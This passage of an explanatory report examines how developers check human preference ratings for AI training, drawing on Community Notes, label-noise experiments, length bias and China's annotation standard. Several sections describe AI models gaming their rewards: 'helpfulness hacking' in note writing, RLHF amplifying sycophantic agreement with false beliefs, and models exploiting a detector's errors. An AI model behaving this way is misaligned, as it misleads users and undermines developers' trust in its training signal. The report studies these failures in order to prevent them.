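The original version then gave each note a provisional label and dropped anyone whose ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time. It counted only ratings made before a label could appear, so that raters couldn't copy the outcome. This filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of the raters, and the algorithm ran again on the rest.

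Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this type of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". The researchers used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the 41% may overstate the effect. A later survey found a reduction of 26%, but it included notes with lower scores than public display requires. Neither survey directly tested whether the notes were true, and the algorithm could still choose a false note that appeals to all sides.

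### Raters who learn to agree

In September 2022, X began to score volunteers by how often their ratings matched the final result. New volunteers needed a good enough score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened next.

The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between raters' alignment with a note and their rating of it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that minority raters had begun to anticipate the majority.

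This explanation is plausible, but the study compares the periods before and after the change without a control group, and Elon Musk bought Twitter in the same autumn. People who were active before the change did shift more than newcomers, which fits the explanation.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by predictability instead. Their method predicts each person's rating from the note, the person's generosity and the person's viewpoint, then gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to the predictions. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority therefore keeps their influence. In the Community Notes data, the method predicted new ratings better than the existing algorithm. But like duplicate items, it can miss a rater who consistently applies the wrong rule, because that rater is also predictable.

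### Training AI on community ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using these ratings to train AI models that write notes. Both people and AI models would write notes, but only people would rate them. Three of the researchers work on Community Notes at X.

The training method is called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would learn to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note. The developer would combine these predicted ratings into an expected value of i_n and give the AI model a higher reward for notes with a higher value. A note that delights a large majority but angers everyone else would score poorly under RLCF, although it could earn a high reward in ordinary RLHF.

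Li, De and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding novelty as well. They also warn that AI models could write more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

The proposal does not include a trained model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained one with a method called RLCF, but it used citations of research papers as the community's feedback instead of ratings from people with different viewpoints.

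AI models already write notes on X. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a field test in which 13.1% of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human-written ones. However, 1.1% of the AI notes were judged not helpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. The AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers their chances of reaching helpful status under the algorithm.

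In February 2026, X added notes that its AI model Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. The feedback changes the note's text but doesn't train the model. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* and found that the feedback made the notes more helpful. The notes still reached helpful status less often than those written by people or AI alone, and a main reason was that they got too few ratings.

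The same shortage would limit this approach for preference ratings. The original algorithm used only notes with at least five ratings, and only ratings from people who had rated at least ten notes. At five minutes per rating, collecting five ratings for each of 40,000 pairs would take about 16,700 hours. Rating every pair once and having a second person fully review it would take about 6,660 hours.

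## When indirect supervision is enough

A developer who can't afford several ratings per pair or a second person to review each rating has to accept that some ratings will be wrong. Training a model on the ratings can average out many careless errors, but not errors that come from a habit many raters share.

### Careless raters and biased raters

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A with probability p. In the effort model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, where a share η of ratings are careful and the rest are coin flips, A's share of the actual ratings is

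ηp + (1 − η) / 2

With p = 0.7 and η = 0.8, A wins 66% of the ratings instead of 70%. Careless ratings move this share towards 50% but never past it, so A stays ahead and the developer only needs more ratings. For close pairs, matching the precision of fully careful raters takes about 1/η² = 1.56 times as many ratings. At p = 0.7 the exact figure is 1.67, because ratings vary more when the split is closer to even.

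Individual checks therefore look expensive. Even a perfect reviewer, who replaced every coin flip with a careful judgement, would make each rating worth only about 1.56 unreviewed ones, while roughly doubling the cost. Spending the extra money on new ratings would double their number instead. If the errors are purely random and there are enough new pairs to rate, a full review is the better purchase only when η, the share of items rated carefully, is below about 71%, so that 1/η² exceeds 2.

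Now suppose that 60% of raters are always careful and the other 40% always pick the longer answer. If the better answer is shorter and careful raters pick it with probability p = 0.7, it wins only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the ratings. The table shows how often a majority vote would favour that answer.

| Ratings per pair | All raters careful | All raters careful on 80% of items | 40% of raters always pick the longer answer |
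|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% | 42% |
| 11 | 92% | 87% | 29% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5% |

In the last column, more ratings make the wrong result more certain. The order reverses once the share of raters who prefer longer answers exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold is 44% when careful raters strongly prefer the shorter answer (p = 0.9), but only 9% when it is a close call (p = 0.55).

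The same raters give the better answer 82% of the votes when it is also the longer one. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pairs would fit them best by adding 0.60 points for being better, when the correct amount is 0.85, and 0.92 points for being longer.

A systematic error in ratings damages the reward model only if it depends on something that differs between the two answers being compared. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), shifting raters' scores in one direction barely affected the reward model because the answers stayed in the same order. Random labels did more harm. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 72.2% with three quarters random, and close to chance when all of them were.

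*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with systematic distortions more harmful than random noise. But its system had to predict the scores themselves, so a shift in the scores counted as an error. The comparison is also uneven, because the published figures are for random noise in 30% of raters and systematic distortions in 50%.

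### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers usually study noise by reversing some labels rather than by replacing them with coin flips. A coin flip is right half the time, so reversing 10% of labels at random is equivalent to an effort rate of 80%, and reversing 30% to an effort rate of 40%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind at Google, reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used a large reward model to label which answers were better and treated those labels as correct. They then added errors to the labels, trained a smaller language model on them with DPO, and measured how often the smaller model's answers beat the ones it gave before this training.

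When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a 45% error rate and became harmful only at 50%, when the labels carried no information. Dropping the pairs with the least certain verdicts helped against some types of error.

Gao and colleagues tested three types of error: random reversals, errors that were more likely on close pairs, and random errors in the underlying scores. They found that all three did similar harm at the same error rate, and concluded that the type of error doesn't matter, only the rate. But none of the three favoured a particular kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to systematic errors.

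Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found a similar decline with a newer model and tested ways to prevent it. They randomly reversed up to 30% of 19,852 comparisons. The table shows how often each resulting model beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, so 50% means the two models were equally good.

| Labels reversed | Equivalent effort rate | Ordinary DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
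|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 60% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 40% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The amount of data stayed the same throughout, so the falling figures for ordinary DPO show the effect of noise but not whether more ratings could make up for it. rDPO corrects for a known overall error rate. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO (the method Luo and colleagues propose) use the model's own preferences to judge which labels look wrong. RW-DPO gives each comparison a weight from 1 (trust the label) through 0.5 (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight only when the model's preference clearly contradicts the label.

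Both methods performed well when labels were reversed, but they also beat ordinary DPO when none were, so part of their advantage is unrelated to the added errors. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. Another reward model judged the answers, so the win rates may partly reflect that model's biases.

Having only one rating per pair limits what any such method can find. If careful raters would split 70 to 30 and the one rating favors the less popular answer, that rating may be an error or a sincere minority view. Luo and colleagues prove that if half of the labels were reversed, even someone who knew the true split would misclassify 30% of the labels on such pairs, and 5% on pairs with a 95 to 5 split.

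Errors that depend on a feature of the answers are harder to correct than random ones. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues compared the feature weights each method learned with the true weights. The angle between ordinary DPO's weights and the true ones was about 22 degrees when preferences were reversed at random, and 34 degrees when the reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. RW-DPO did best on the second kind of reversal, but its angle was still 32 degrees.

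A developer may not notice even random errors, because ordinary accuracy tests are not very sensitive to wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in Anthropic's public set of 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models on them. With 10% reversed, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on test pairs. Its verdict changed on about 11% of those pairs, although some verdicts would probably change between any two training runs.

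Noise also made Wu's reward models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random rater errors can therefore cause a systematic error in the model, probably because length is easy to learn when the labels carry little other information.

Wu also found that it matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed the training signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Guessing on close pairs isn't necessarily as harmful, because a rater who guessed would get about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than other errors.

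All of these errors were artificial. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which is about wrong answer keys rather than ratings, notes that real errors are often systematic and ambiguous.

### How training amplifies a shared bias

A preference for longer answers is one of the best-documented biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which raters tended to choose the longer answer and one in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length.

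The same paper cites two attempts to remove the bias afterwards. One balanced the lengths in the data, and the other separated length from quality inside the reward model. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where length matters and raters prefer the longer answer.

Reward models can even favour features that people dislike. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that several superficial features had an average correlation with preference of +0.36 for trained models and –0.12 for people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A developer who checks only the ratings would miss these disagreements, so the reward model needs to be tested separately.

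Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a small bias grows. They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 62% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. If the rewards don't otherwise differ, a model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training will do so 29% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 4.

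This analysis assumes unlimited ratings, so the bias doesn't come from having too few. To see how common it is, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

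They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such answers, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the false belief. They haven't tested this, but having someone else rate the answers would be an easy precaution.

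### What a random sample can find

If a share b of all ratings is bad, a random sample of n ratings contains at least one bad one with probability

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance, and the time it takes at five minutes per rating.

| Share of bad ratings | Sample needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
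| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

Random samples therefore reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. A fault in 0.1% of 40,000 ratings affects 40 of them. Forty scattered careless mistakes hardly matter, but if all 40 ratings favour answers that overlook a dangerous drug interaction, they may account for most of what the reward model learns about the subject.

A developer who knows where such errors are likely can look there. If 1,000 of the 40,000 pairs concern medicines and contain all 40 bad ratings, the rate among them is 4%. A random sample of about 74 medical pairs then has a 95% chance of including at least one bad rating, and takes about six hours to review.

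These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad rating. If 5% of ratings are bad, a reviewer who spots only half of them needs to check 119 items instead of 59. In the Anthropic data that Wu used, researchers had agreed with raters only about 63% of the time, so a reviewer would often struggle to tell an error from a difference of opinion.

Finding out whether errors tend to favour the same kind of answer takes more work. Suppose 10% of ratings are wrong and a reviewer checks 1,000 of them, which takes about 83 hours and turns up about 100 errors. If the errors are unrelated to length and the worse answer is the longer one in half of all pairs, about 50 errors will favour the longer answer. Chance alone would produce 65 or more only about 0.2% of the time. A developer can also count how often the longer answer wins in the whole dataset without reading any answers, but can't tell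 from that count whether the longer answers were better.

None of this helps unless someone inspects the data. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug by inspecting examples by hand, months after the dataset's release. Comparing even a dozen preferred answers with the underlying ratings would probably have exposed it sooner.

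Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak substitute for a second opinion. Wu had 50 people choose between two AI answers and then justify some of their choices. For four pairs per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They didn't object in 91% of these 200 cases. One person chose one explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

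About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so politeness may explain part of the result. But a developer who reads only the explanation can easily mistake an answer the rater rejected for one the rater preferred.

### China's annotation standard

A developer can also combine sample checks with individual ones. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025) takes this approach. It has been in force since 1 November 2025 and explicitly covers preference ratings.

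The organisation in charge must write rules that state the aim, the method and the measures of quality, with separate rules for ordinary task data and safety data. Raters receive training and must pass a test before they start. They retrain and retake the test at regular intervals or when the rules change substantially, and those who fail lose permission to work, at least temporarily.

The standard also divides the work between four roles. Some people produce the ratings and others review them, and nobody may do both in the same task. An arbitrator settles disagreements, and a supervisor checks samples of everyone's work. The two kinds of data then go through different checks.

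| | Ordinary task data | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Teach the model to perform tasks | Make the model's answers safer |
| Minimum check | A manual sample from every batch | Approval of every item by at least one reviewer |
| When the whole batch is void | The sample contains illegal or harmful content | More than 5% of the safety items fail |

If the sample of ordinary data contains inaccurate content, the organisation has to redo that work, but the rest of the batch can stand.

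The standard recommends that at least 3% of the data be safety data. In a set of 40,000 pairs, that minimum is 1,200 pairs. Reviewing them individually takes about 100 hours, compared with 3,330 hours for the whole set. This seems a sensible use of reviewers' time, provided the organisation sorts the items correctly.

The standard doesn't specify how large the samples of ordinary data must be, which is a weakness. A developer who checked three items per batch would seem to meet the sampling clause, but if 5% of items were bad, they would have only a 14% chance of finding one. However, other clauses call for reviewers to examine the results and to check prompts and answers "comprehensively", so a strict auditor might expect more than a small sample.

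The examples in the appendix are also too easy to prepare raters for close comparisons. In one, a user asks for an introduction to Beijing, and the bad answer advises visiting Nanjing instead. Auditors mostly inspect documents and work records, and the standard sets no minimum agreement rate. A company could therefore pass the audit even if its raters share a bias.

The standard's idea of safety is partly political. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated an earlier draft, which differs from the final text. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* notes that safety in the draft includes protecting people from physical harm as well as censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that presents China unfavourably.

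The final text refers to a list of risks in GB/T 45654-2025, a related standard on AI services. CSET describes the draft of that standard as mainly concerned with content the Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. A batch with a low failure rate may therefore contain sound medical advice, politically acceptable answers, or both.

GB/T 45674 isn't legally binding in itself, because the T in its number marks a recommended standard, but companies may have good reason to follow it. According to CSET's translation, the related standard supports the official filing and registration of AI services and suggests using GB/T 45674 alongside it for annotation. China's binding Interim Measures for generative AI services separately require clear annotation rules, sample checks and training. CSET considers it unclear how far authorities can enforce the stricter parts of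 the related standard, given fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

There seems to be no published evidence on whether GB/T 45674 has made ratings more consistent or accurate. In April 2024, the committee responsible for it invited companies to join pilot trials of three generative AI standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft guideline from the Chinese trade association CECC, cites GB/T 45674, which suggests that the industry is adopting the standard but doesn't show that it works.

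A company could learn more by having independent experts re-rate a random sample of its data from before and after it adopted the standard. It would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty and hide from the experts which period each rating came from.

### Conditions for relying on indirect supervision

A developer can reasonably skip individual checks if errors are mostly random, no single rating matters much, several raters judge some of the same items, and the criteria have passed a test. However, there are arguments against relying on each condition.

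The most important condition is that raters' errors are random, and it is also the hardest to confirm. The experiments with reversed labels suggest that training tolerates many random errors, and Anthropic trained a useful assistant in 2022 without filtering raters by the quality of their labels. But a developer can test for a shared bias only after thinking of it. OpenAI's 2019 instructions, for example, didn't mention copying, and its model then learned to copy. Random errors also cancel out only over many ratings. If only ten pairs in the dataset concern a particular drug, two careless ratings may decide what the model learns about it.

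Low stakes are easier to recognise. For example, a careless choice between two friendly greetings will hardly affect a model trained on 40,000 pairs. But someone has to identify the high-stakes items before deciding which ones to check, and a question about two medicines can look like any other request for information. The stakes also depend on how the developer uses the rating. A mistake in a gold item could get a good rater dismissed, and a mistake in a small test set could help the wrong model win a comparison. Gold items and test items therefore deserve individual checks, even if the training data doesn't.

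Having several raters judge the same pairs shows how much they disagree and where the criteria are unclear. This overlap doesn't have to cover every pair. Collecting two extra ratings for 5% of 40,000 pairs takes 4,000 ratings, or about 333 hours, a tenth of the time the original ratings took. If errors are random, any money left over is probably better spent on new pairs. Overlap can't reveal mistakes that the raters share, so to find those the developer needs raters with different knowledge. Adding a pharmacist to the medical pairs will probably reveal more than adding a fourth person with no medical training.

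Criteria should pass two tests. Raters who use them should agree with their author on new items, and a small model trained on a pilot batch should behave as the developer intended. The second test matters because raters who follow a bad rule all make the same mistake. Reading a hundred answers from a pilot model would probably have revealed the copying in 2019. However, a larger model may exploit a loophole that the pilot model did not, and the developer has to repeat the test whenever the criteria change.

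If any of these conditions fails, a second person can help only by noticing what the first missed. On the question about two medicines, a single rating from a pharmacist would be worth more than a layperson's rating reviewed by another layperson.
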